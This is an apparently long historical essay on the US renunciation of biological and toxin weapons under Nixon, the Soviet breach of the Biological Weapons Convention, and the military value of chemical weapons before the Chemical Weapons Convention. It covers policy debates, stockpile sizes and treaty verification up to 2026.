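The scientific definition supported the Pentagon's position. Toxins come from living things but do not reproduce, and recent reports by the UN secretary-general and the World Health Organization had classed them as chemicals. DuBridge agreed. Nixon could therefore have kept toxins without breaking his promise. Most of the reasons he had given on 25 November did not apply to them either, since toxins cannot spread from person to person or cause an epidemic.

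On 31 December Kissinger ordered a separate review of toxins in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*. Officials considered three options: keeping the right to make toxins by any method, keeping it only for toxins that chemists could make without living organisms, or giving up everything except defensive research. The Joint Chiefs wanted the first. The Army had plans for toxins, and the Chiefs thought one incapacitating type deserved further development. Laird's department leaned towards the second option and wanted research into producing toxins chemically, which the United States could not yet do.

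The minutes of the review meeting on 29 January 1970 record a discussion of how useful toxins would be as weapons. Vannoy said that the military had paid very little attention to toxins while it was working on germs. He thought they might prove to be "the best thing we have" and did not want to rule them out while so little was known. McRae replied that ordinary gas masks gave good protection, so toxins would be useful mainly for surprising an enemy. Kissinger reasoned that toxins were therefore a poor weapon for retaliation, since the United States had promised not to use chemical weapons first and an enemy who had used toxins would already have masks. McRae agreed and added that a commander who had to choose would prefer the chemical weapons he already had.

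The study counted less than 15 pounds of lethal toxin and 100 pounds of incapacitating toxin in the existing stock, which it rated as "only a token military capability". An earlier staff paper put the incapacitating toxin at a few hundred pounds. The Army also had some old poisoned bullets, which it was already scrapping. The United States had no factory that could make toxins in quantity, and Vannoy said that budgetary reasons alone ruled out a crash programme.

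The officials who opposed keeping toxins worried mostly about appearances. McRae asked whether making toxins in biological laboratories would mean resuming biological production indirectly. Frank Shakespeare, who ran the government's information agency, thought it would undo the effect of Nixon's statement. Pedersen observed that toxins might be chemicals, but the public thought of them as biological. Kissinger worried instead that if the government gave up all toxins, it might have to check whether each of its chemical weapons also occurred in nature, and the whole argument about chemical weapons might start again. He seemed to favour the middle option, although he said the military case for toxins had not convinced him.

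On 14 February 1970 the White House announced that Nixon had given up all toxin weapons, however they were made, and would keep only defensive research. The Pentagon had sent Kissinger its arguments for the other options two days earlier.

The United States probably gave up slightly more with this decision than with the first, even though it had much less to destroy. The Joint Chiefs were no longer defending the arsenal Nixon gave up in November, but in February he overruled both them and his defence secretary to give up weapons that nobody had studied well enough to dismiss. The Pentagon again lost a possible future capability. Nixon accepted the loss largely to protect the credit he had won in November, which suggests that military uselessness was not his only reason for either decision.

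### What went and what stayed

In July 1970 Laird sent Nixon a plan to destroy all the germs, toxins and associated weapons. The inventory included 220 pounds of anthrax. Laird also planned to hand Pine Bluff's biological plant and the Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland to the health department. The destruction took about three years.

| | Before the decision | After it |
|---|---|---|
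| Stocks of germs and toxins | Ready for use in several kinds of munitions | None, apart from research samples and a secret CIA store |
| Time needed to start production | 30 days | Two to three years |
| Biological research budget | About $20 million a year | About $10 million a year |
| Pine Bluff biological plant | Army production | Civilian toxicology centre from 1971 |
| Research on offensive uses | Allowed | Allowed only where defence required it |
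| Chemical weapons | Kept for deterrence and retaliation | Kept for deterrence and retaliation |

The longer delay before production is the clearest measure of what the armed forces lost, though it may overstate the loss. In October, Pedersen asked whether the country could convert commercial plants in wartime. Vannoy agreed that this might shorten the delay, but he thought the delivery systems would be as hard to make as the agents.

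The research programme was the main hedge. Nixon's order allowed work on the offensive aspects of biological agents when it was needed to decide what defences the country should have. The Chiefs had argued that nobody could design defences without knowing what an attacker might do, and the other agencies accepted this. But as Wright points out, the rule defined permitted research by its motive rather than by what it produced. A scientist could do much the same experiment for a permitted purpose or a forbidden one. At the October meeting, McRae had suggested a more practical limit, which was to exclude the engineering work that would allow quick production.

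The officials who made the rule did not fully understand it. In July 1970 Michael Guhin, of Kissinger's staff, proposed a review of whether any biological research still had to be secret, and cited Kissinger's own statements as evidence of the confusion. The first annual review, in February 1971, found that only work on warning systems might need to be secret, because an enemy who knew their characteristics might evade them. It also found American intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programmes inadequate, although the 1969 order had told the CIA to keep watching other countries.

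The CIA also kept a small store of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders, as a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed in 1975. The agency had worked with Fort Detrick from 1952 to 1970, partly on ways of assassinating foreign leaders. The store was hardly a deliberate national hedge, since Nixon had ordered the opposite, but a foreign government could not know that. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the American programme had never ended.

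### A weapon that could kill on a large scale

Tucker makes the most serious case that the United States gave up a useful weapon. He says secret American trials in the Pacific in 1964 proved that biological attacks on whole cities were feasible. He calls Nixon's public reasons "demonstrably false", because years of testing had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably, and none of those in the arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have caused the global epidemics that Nixon warned about. In his account, Nixon closed the programme just as 25 years of work was succeeding.

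McRae, by contrast, had told the October meeting that the government had little data with which to judge the weapons, even for an attack on an island. Both views may be right. The large trials exposed animals to the agents, and volunteers took part only in tests of agents that do not normally kill. A general could learn from such tests that a weapon would cause many casualties, but not how many enemy troops would be too ill to fight on a given day.

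The officials knew that the weapons could kill. Vannoy said in October that they would be highly effective against civilians, and Henry Loomis, another participant, mentioned American experiments with similar results. But the officials were judging the weapons' military usefulness. The United States could already destroy any Soviet city within an hour, so a slower way of killing the same people added little.

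Mauroni, who has spent his career on defence against these weapons, calls the nuclear argument "popular but insufficient". It explains why the United States would not start a biological war. But a president who faced a limited biological attack and had no biological weapons might have to choose between a nuclear reply and a weak one. Wheeler made the same point, and the argument about redundancy does not fully answer it. The chemical weapons that Nixon kept met much of this need, since they allowed a reply short of nuclear war and worked far faster than germs. DuBridge told the council that he would rather turn to chemical weapons than nuclear ones. The United States lost the ability to answer a biological attack with biological weapons, which even Wheeler was willing to give up.

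The United States therefore gave up little, but it had thousands of nuclear warheads and a large chemical arsenal. A poorer state with neither would have seen in the same trials a cheap way to threaten cities, which was what worried Swyter. Ed Regis, whose history of the programme Tucker was reviewing, called Nixon's decision naive because the Soviet Union went on making biological weapons after signing the treaty. Tucker thinks this too harsh, and believes that many more states would have pursued the weapons if the United States had kept its own. The Soviet programme affects how much the United States gave up only if an American arsenal would have deterred that programme or reduced its effects, and the Joint Chiefs had not thought the arsenal worth arguing hard to keep.

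## Why did the Soviet Union sign the biological weapons ban and break it?

The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the treaty banning biological weapons on 10 April 1972. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, but the Soviet Union was starting to build the largest biological weapons programme any country has ever had. Soviet officials denied its existence for the next twenty years.

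### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in kinds or amounts that no medical, defensive or other peaceful purpose justifies. They also promise to have no weapons for delivering them, and to destroy any existing stocks or convert them to peaceful use. The ban depends on purpose because vaccine makers work with the same germs as weapons designers, so an inspector who found a dangerous germ in a laboratory would still have to work out why it was there.

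Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that the convention began as a British draft that also banned research and provided for on-site verification, and that the Americans and Soviets removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. The British verification plan would only have let the UN secretary-general investigate complaints. Under the final text, a state that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

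Moscow still opposed inspections on Soviet territory, and until 1971 it also opposed any ban that separated biological weapons from chemical ones. American negotiators had little reason to risk the treaty by insisting on inspections, because after Nixon's decision the United States would go without biological weapons whatever inspectors found in Soviet laboratories.

### The secret programme

Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a history based on interviews with former scientists and managers, some papers of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and declassified American and British records. The papers from the years when Soviet leaders made the decision are still secret.

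The Soviet armed forces had worked on biological weapons since 1928. According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971. If Leitenberg's date is right, Soviet leaders knew when they approved the expansion that the treaty would not provide for inspectors, because the superpowers had already settled its text.

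The expanded programme aimed to use genetic engineering, then new, to make germs better suited to war. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise but answered to the military. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the rest. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, and the 2012 history puts the total staff at about 65,000, including scientists, engineers and support staff. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order, whereas in 1969 General Wheeler had measured the American stockpile in pounds.

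The first public sign of the programme came in April 1979, when an accident caused an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) recounts that the United States concluded the germs had come from a Soviet weapons facility. In 1984 it formally accused Moscow of keeping an offensive programme. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised Kissinger, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 he took a team to the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

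Better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main research institutes, defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, the American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. The papers also show that in November 1986 officials proposed destroying the stockpile and keeping everything else.

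In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, under American pressure, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and ordered it to stop. That September Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military laboratories, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Western aid money opened the Biopreparat and agricultural sites, which turned to civilian work, but the three main military laboratories stayed closed. Under Vladimir Putin the government withdrew Yeltsin's admission and now says all the Soviet work was defensive.

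### Why Moscow wanted the weapon

One explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe Nixon had ended the American programme. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were still making biological weapons. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief. They had run a campaign to mislead Soviet scientists since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent was still telling Moscow that the American offensive programme continued in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

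*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history that the false stories "may have led to" a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg concluded, from interviews with former Soviet officials, that the campaign had not influenced the decision to violate the convention. Both judgements could be right if the stories affected which weapons the Soviets made rather than whether they made any. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found a site where the Americans could have been doing the work. The Central Committee papers do not mention the campaign, but this is weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992 and the decision was made fifteen years earlier.

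Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth, and that people who wanted the programme for other reasons used the American threat to argue for it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with access to the party leadership, wanted to rebuild Soviet genetics, which had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Ovchinnikov is supposed to have said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal. Pasechnik had heard from colleagues that Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, modelled on a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin for an atomic bomb.

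Ovchinnikov's military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the biological programme since 1954. In the late 1960s some defence ministry officials told Smirnov that his programme achieved little and was unnecessary because Soviet nuclear forces were growing. American officials made the same argument about their own programme, and Nixon heard it in a meeting with the State Department, the CIA and his science adviser. In Moscow, by contrast, Leonid Brezhnev left military decisions to the defence ministry, and secrecy meant that very few people knew about the programme, so Smirnov's critics had nobody to appeal to.

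The two countries may also have planned for different wars. Soviet planners thought in the early 1970s that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and would recover better from a nuclear war. Zilinskas suggests that they wanted biological weapons to hinder that recovery. But Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and he found no evidence of a biological warhead for long-range missiles. The range of the delivery systems was better suited to targets in Europe and China. Many of the scientists interviewed named China, which had fought border clashes with Soviet troops in 1969 and could call on far more soldiers. But none of these scientists had clearance for the war plans, so they were either repeating what military colleagues had told them or guessing.

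Lastly, the treaty made biological weapons more attractive to the Soviet Union. The other parties would stop making them and might neglect their defences, and no inspector would visit Soviet laboratories. Zilinskas lists the good chance of secrecy among six factors behind the decision. Secrecy had a drawback, because a secret weapon cannot deter anyone, and deterrence was the main use that the American Joint Chiefs had claimed for their biological weapons. The chance of secrecy is also a better explanation of why Soviet leaders thought they could cheat than of why they wanted to.

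The best-supported explanation is that Ovchinnikov wanted money for his science, Smirnov wanted to save his programme, and hardly anyone could stop them. But this account comes mainly from civilian scientists, who would naturally notice Ovchinnikov's part more than the General Staff's. The scale of the spending leaves little doubt that the Soviet state wanted the weapon, whatever its reasons.

### Free for one side only

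The convention was therefore shallow for the United States and would have been deep for the Soviet Union if it had complied. The earlier example of states A and B shows why this combination is dangerous. Suppose that A does not want the weapon (*a* = 1, *m* = 1) and B does (*a* = 4, *m* = 4). If neither builds it, both get 0. If only B builds it, B gets 2 and A gets −6. If A then builds it too, A's payoff falls to −7, so A will not respond in kind, and B can predict this and keep cheating. If both states wanted the weapon, each could credibly threaten to build it if the other did, but A cannot because it has no use for the weapon.

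A must then punish B in some other way, and for that it needs evidence. During the 1980s American satellites photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. Washington refused to conclude new agreements on strategic arms until Moscow dealt with it. According to Ford, the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had begun dismantling the radar. But in the same years Gorbachev's government denied that the biological weapons programme existed. Germ laboratories look ordinary from above, so the Americans had to rely on a defector's account.

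Ford, then the State Department's senior arms control official, argued that Moscow cheats more when its rivalry with Washington is intense. He told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Virtual Roundtable* that arms control with such a country is "least reliable when having it is most urgent". The biological programme, the gravest case of cheating, does not fit this pattern well. Soviet leaders expanded it as relations were improving, a few months before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first SALT agreement, and kept it going through Gorbachev's reforms. The decision seems to have depended more on the appeal of the weapon and the low risk of discovery than on the state of relations.

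### Suspicions and talks in 2026

The U.S. State Department (2025) said in its April 2025 compliance report that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, and that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It made the same charge against North Korea and raised concerns about work in China and Iran. The published evidence on Russia consists largely of renovations at a former Soviet weapons institute and gaps in the annual declarations that parties to the convention have promised to exchange since the 1980s. Russia's declarations have never mentioned its military sites. This evidence justifies suspicion, but a government may keep inspectors out even when it has no weapons to hide, as Iraq did in the 1990s. The department has also changed its judgement while the laboratories stayed closed to inspectors. In its 2005 report it accused Russia of running an offensive programme,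 but in its 2010 report it found no sign that Russian research at the time broke the convention.

Foreign governments can still do little except ask Russia for information. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) reports that an employee of a Russian plague research institute died in October 2026 and that officials gave conflicting accounts. The State Department asked Moscow for more information (Knox, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, 2026). Neither government has called the incident a treaty matter.

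In 2022 Russia made an accusation of its own, becoming the first state to take a complaint under the convention to the Security Council. It claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing military work, and the Council rejected its request for an investigation. In June 2026 the Russian defence ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported the charge, and pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories that studied dangerous germs, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The map is weak evidence, because public health laboratories everywhere do such work and the convention allows it.

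In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Talks then stalled until a review conference in 2022 set up a working group to discuss verification and other subjects. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on nearly all the text about compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned them that without a final agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

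The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates to reach consensus so that the next review conference could consider their report in 2027. The text on verification mostly lists what later discussions might cover and does not provide for inspections. The United States has proposed using AI to help verify the ban, but the parties have not yet decided what they would check.

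## Had chemical weapons lost their military value before they were banned?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, seems much more demanding than the biological treaty. It requires factory inspections, which the biological treaty does not, and eight countries had to destroy about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under it. How much its parties gave up, though, depends on how useful gas still was to them, and soldiers had disagreed about that since 1915.

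### What gas did in war

The German army released chlorine near Ypres, in Belgium, in April 1915. French troops fled and left a gap several miles wide, but the Germans had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. By the end of the First World War the two sides had used about 124,000 tons of gas, which caused about 1.3 million casualties and killed about 91,000 people, roughly one in a hundred of the war's military dead. Once soldiers had good masks, gas mainly wounded and slowed them. It caused more than a quarter of American casualties, but only about 2 percent of the Americans it injured died. The Russian army, which received good masks late, lost more men to gas than any other.

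Many experts still regarded gas as an ordinary weapon after the First World War. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee unanimously advised governments to limit gas only as they might limit high explosive, by forbidding its use on cities. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead, according to *Norms and Deterrence*, by the political scientists Price and Tannenwald. Other delegates accepted the ban because it repeated older promises and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Many states reserved the right to retaliate when they joined the Protocol, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first.

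Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used it in China. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had large stocks but did not use them on each other's armies.

Iraq's war with Iran is the main evidence that gas still worked in the 1980s. Iraq used it from 1983 to 1988, at first to break up massed Iranian attacks and later to support its own offensives. Iranian troops had too little protective equipment, and the CIA later estimated that gas had caused more than 50,000 Iranian casualties. In April 1988 Iraq used it while retaking the Faw peninsula in about two days. By then Iraq also had far more tanks, aircraft and guns than Iran, so it is hard to tell how much gas contributed to the victory. Gas was deadliest against people with no protection, such as the several thousand Kurdish civilians whom Iraqi aircraft killed in the town of Halabja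 in March 1988.

### Why well-equipped armies needed it less

A trained soldier with a good mask and suit has little to fear from gas. Price and Tannenwald write that no other recent offensive weapon is so easy to defend against. But suits are hot and clumsy, and troops wearing them work slowly. When both armies are well equipped, gas therefore mostly slows the enemy.

Gas was also hard to supply and to plan with. It needed guarded depots and specially trained units, and the amount of ammunition needed for a given task could vary tenfold with conditions such as the weather. Commanders had to keep their own troops off contaminated ground. By the 1980s guided conventional weapons could hit a bunker or a tank without these difficulties. America's European allies also objected because a chemical war against the Soviet Union would have been fought largely in West Germany, among their own civilians.

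Nuclear weapons were another substitute, but, as in the 1969 argument over biological weapons, they were ill suited to answering a small attack, so the Pentagon wanted chemical weapons of its own. If only the Soviet Union had them, American troops would have to fight in protective suits while Soviet troops would not. The Pentagon's policy was to retaliate quickly and burden the enemy's forces at least as heavily, according to its once-secret paper *Report on Plans for Modernizing a Substantially Reduced Binary Stockpile* (1989).

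In the example of states A and B, this is close to an assurance problem. The United States had promised not to use gas first, so it would gain little from being the only country with gas, but something from matching a Soviet arsenal. This fits the American position in 1989, when Washington offered to cut its stock by 80 percent, to 5,000 tons, if Moscow came down to the same level.

### The Pentagon's last chemical weapons

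Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly to protect chemical ones, but American factories then made no new chemical weapons for 18 years. In the early 1970s the Army came close to abolishing its Chemical Corps. It reconsidered after the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when Israel captured Soviet-made vehicles that protected their crews against gas.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration asked Congress to pay for "binary" weapons, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until shortly before reaching the target. They were the only weapons Congress refused to fund in Reagan's first term, according to *Curtains for Chemical Weapons*, a May 1990 editorial in The Christian Science Monitor. George Bush, then vice president, twice broke Senate ties in their favour in 1983. Congress agreed to fund them in 1985, on condition that the Army destroy its old stock, and chemical weapons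 production resumed in 1987.

The Pentagon paper of November 1989, which predates the decision, shows that the services wanted binary weapons but did not plan to spend much on them. The Joint Chiefs had asked in October 1985 for enough to last 30 days of global war, and their target in 1989 was 8,238 tons. The Pentagon planned to have about 6,600 tons by 2000, in artillery shells, rocket warheads and a bomb called Bigeye. Buying the rest would cost about $2.7 billion over eleven years, less than a tenth of one percent of the defence budget.

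The paper expressed doubt about getting even this. It described the Bigeye bomb as the most important part of the deterrent, but Congress had twice refused to let production begin, and the bomb had repeatedly run into technical trouble. The Christian Science Monitor reported that production of the artillery shell had stalled because the two American companies that could supply a necessary ingredient refused to do so.

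In May 1990 Bush, by then president, decided to end production, against the wishes of the Pentagon, which had campaigned for chemical weapons since the early 1970s. On 1 June he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that each country would stop making them and cut its stock to 5,000 tons, then to 500 tons after a worldwide treaty. The Soviet Union had already announced a halt in 1987. It accepted the 500-ton reserve in return for an end to American production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accord Reducing Chemical Arms to Be Signed Today* (1990). Bush had insisted on the reserve as insurance until every country able to make the weapons joined a ban, as his arms control adviser Edward Rowny recalls in a memoir. The reserve was small, since a French study had put the smallest militarily significant stockpile at 1,000 tons.

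The United States probably gave up little by deciding to stop production. That July the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, cancelled tests of Bigeye, withdrew a request for about $140 million and prepared to mothball the factories. A Senate aide told the Los Angeles Times (*Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*) that Congress would almost certainly have cancelled the programmes if Cheney had not. The Soviet threat in Europe was also shrinking fast. Without the decision, argument over this small programme would probably have gone on for a few more years before Congress ended it.

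On 13 May 1991, Bush also gave up the reserve. In his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (Bush, 1991), he promised that once a worldwide convention took effect, the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation, and would destroy its whole stock within ten years. Critics objected that this would leave the United States exposed to countries that did not sign, and the Heritage Foundation urged him in *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms* to keep a small stockpile as a deterrent.

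Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs from 1985 to 1989, later defended the ban in a newspaper column, *A Pact Critical to the Nation's Security*. He wrote that "we give up nothing", because after the Gulf War of 1991 the military had concluded that its overall strength was a better deterrent. He was urging the Senate to ratify the convention, so he had a reason to play down the loss. He had also been chairman when the Chiefs asked for thousands of tons of new weapons. The Gulf War may explain why Bush gave up retaliation and the reserve in 1991, but it cannot explain why he ended production, because he did that before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

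It is less clear what the Soviet Union gave up. It admitted to having about 40,000 to 50,000 tons, while the Pentagon estimated 75,000. Soviet leaders plainly wanted to get rid of most of this, but some Soviet scientists were secretly developing new nerve agents. One of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the work in 1992, and the authorities jailed him for a time.

### Falling utility, taboo or military culture

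The simplest explanation of the ban is that armies gave up gas because it no longer helped them much. Richard Price, who wrote *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, and Tannenwald disagree. They argue that armed forces have often judged gas useful, so its weaknesses cannot explain why governments treated it so differently from other weapons.

Some scholars trace the stigma against chemical weapons to a series of accidents. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned gas shells before anyone had developed one, largely because they thought the ban mattered little. Germany and its enemies ignored it in the First World War. In the 1920s, chemical companies and gas warfare departments in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, which frightened the public into supporting a ban. Each new agreement then gained authority by repeating an earlier one.

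Price and Tannenwald's best evidence is that states refrained from using chemical weapons where nobody feared retaliation in kind. They cite the wars in Spain, Korea, Indochina, Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan, as well as the Pacific war, in which gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. Some of these examples are weak. The United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and it accused the Soviet Union of using chemical weapons in Afghanistan. The historian Christophe Lafaye has since documented that France used toxic gas against fighters in Algerian caves. Until May 1945, Allied leaders also had to consider that using gas on Japan might start a gas war in Europe.

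*Cooperation under Fire* (1995), by Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Before the Second World War, governments had hoped to restrain all three, but only the restraint on gas lasted. Legro attributes this to military culture, meaning a service's beliefs about how it should fight. Submarine and bomber commanders wanted to use their weapons, while armies thought gas did not suit their way of fighting and neglected it. Price and Tannenwald agree that armies were unprepared for gas warfare, but they think legal and moral opposition was part of the reason, because it had helped to keep gas out of ordinary military practice.

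An episode from July 1944 fits all three explanations. While German flying bombs were falling on London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany and told them to leave morality aside. They advised against the attacks because they expected Germany to retaliate and doubted that gas would be decisive. Churchill was unconvinced, but wrote that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time". The chiefs gave practical reasons, but they may also have disliked gas before they began the study, and Churchill thought the moral objections were strong enough to matter.

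More specific evidence could separate the explanations. The best would be staff studies of particular operations:

- If the officers studied gas carefully and found it ineffective, the reason was utility.
- If they found it effective and politicians refused, the taboo is more likely.
- If they never seriously studied it, military culture is the best candidate.

The war in the Pacific supports Price's argument. Some American officers thought gas would save lives on the Japanese-held islands, but President Roosevelt had ruled out using it first.

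The choice of victims does little to show whether a taboo or low military value restrained states from using gas. Price and Tannenwald point out that states have broken the taboo mostly against peoples they regarded as less civilised. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's conduct by telling Europeans, "You are living on a civilized continent." But the Ethiopians and the Iranians also lacked protection against gas, so an explanation based on military value predicts the same victims. Italy provides a better comparison. Within months of using gas in Ethiopia, it sent troops to Spain, where many of its opponents also lacked masks, and it did not use gas there.

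The timing suggests that falling military value does not fully explain the ban. Armies had good masks by the 1940s, yet the superpowers went on building up stocks for decades. In the United States, the taboo also helped make the weapons less useful. Public disgust made Congress, allied governments and suppliers unwilling to cooperate, and by 1989 the old bombs were nearly obsolete because they did not fit newer aircraft. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, thinks the taboo became strong because inspectors and near-universal condemnation reinforced it. She adds that bans usually collapse when a technology becomes central to military power, which gas never did.

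### What the convention cost

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Its parties may not develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, even in retaliation. As in the biological treaty, whether a chemical is banned depends on its purpose, because industry uses many of the same chemicals. The convention also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which checks that states destroy their weapons and inspects civilian plants.

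Inspections had divided the superpowers for years. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time at government-owned sites. Many analysts thought it wanted to make agreement impossible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987). When the Soviet Union agreed in 1987, the United States had to decide whether it could accept its own proposal, as it also had to in that year's INF talks. Under the more cautious final text, any party can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another, but the host may cover up equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. No party demanded one in the convention's first 28 years.

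Routine inspections placed little burden on industry. Before the Covid pandemic the OPCW inspected about 240 plants a year. Makers of fertiliser, pesticides and plastics had to file reports and admit foreign inspectors, but the American chemical industry supported the treaty. Crowe noted its trade association's estimate that staying out of the treaty could cost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, because the convention restricts trade with countries that have not joined. Congress also limited the inspectors. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

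Destroying the weapons cost far more. In 1985 the US Army expected its programme to cost $1.7 billion, but it cost about $40 billion, partly because nearby residents objected to incinerators. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in 2017. The United States declared about 28,000 tonnes and destroyed the last of them in Kentucky in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. These were the last of the stocks that countries had declared to the OPCW.

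Most of this was a cost of having made the weapons. Some of the American stock dated from the First World War. Long before the convention existed, Congress had ordered the Army to destroy the old weapons because they were obsolete and dangerous.

| What the United States paid or gave up | Amount | Would it have done so without the convention? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the old stock | About $40 billion | Mostly yes, though perhaps more slowly |
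| New binary weapons | About $2.7 billion of planned purchases | Probably, because Congress was close to ending the programme |
| The reserve and the right to retaliate | 500 tons | Probably not in 1991 |
| Inspections of private industry | About 240 a year worldwide | No |

American opponents of the treaty objected to it for other reasons. The U.S. Senate's hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, shows that three former defence secretaries, James Schlesinger, Donald Rumsfeld and Caspar Weinberger, testified against ratification in April 1997. Cheney, who had stopped production in 1990, also opposed it in a letter. Critics mainly argued that nobody could verify the ban, that the worst governments would not join it, and that inspectors would see too much of private companies. The Senate approved the treaty that month by 74 votes to 26.

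Other countries may have given up more. India had denied having chemical weapons, but when it joined the convention, it declared about 1,000 tonnes, which it finished destroying in 2009. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so it had a substitute, whereas a country without nuclear weapons had less reason to sign.

### Who stayed out and who used gas

By 2025 only four states remained outside the convention. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed, and Israel had signed but not ratified. Egypt's refusal follows an argument that several Arab states made in the 1990s. According to Price and Tannenwald, these states saw a double standard in a treaty that took away the poor man's deterrent while Israel kept an undeclared nuclear arsenal. The states did not defend using gas, which Price and Tannenwald take as a sign that the taboo was strengthening.

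Syria was in a similar position to Egypt until August 2013, when a nerve gas attack killed many hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus. Under threat of American strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Price (2013) argued that the attack had unexpectedly strengthened the taboo, because both sides denied using gas, the world condemned it and Syria joined the treaty. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* gives reasons to doubt this. The threatened strikes never came, the Security Council could not agree on how to assign blame for Ghouta, prosecutions seemed unlikely, and chemical attacks continued.

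Later investigations support the doubters on Assad's conduct. Teams from the OPCW and the UN found that his forces had used nerve gas or chlorine in several attacks after he joined the convention. In January 2023 the OPCW concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. In February 2024 it blamed the Islamic State for a 2015 chemical attack. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let the OPCW search for what was left of his chemical weapons programme. In 2025 the agency suspected that more than 100 sites were connected to it, far more than Assad had declared.

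Both main explanations would lead one to expect these attacks. Assad's forces used gas on civilians and on rebels with little protection, as Iraq had done, and then denied it. Other governments have used nerve agents for assassination, where masks do not matter. North Korean agents killed the half-brother of Kim Jong Un in Malaysia in 2017, and Britain holds Russia responsible for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018. In 2025 the United States accused Sudan, a party to the convention, of using chemical weapons in its civil war, which Sudan denied.

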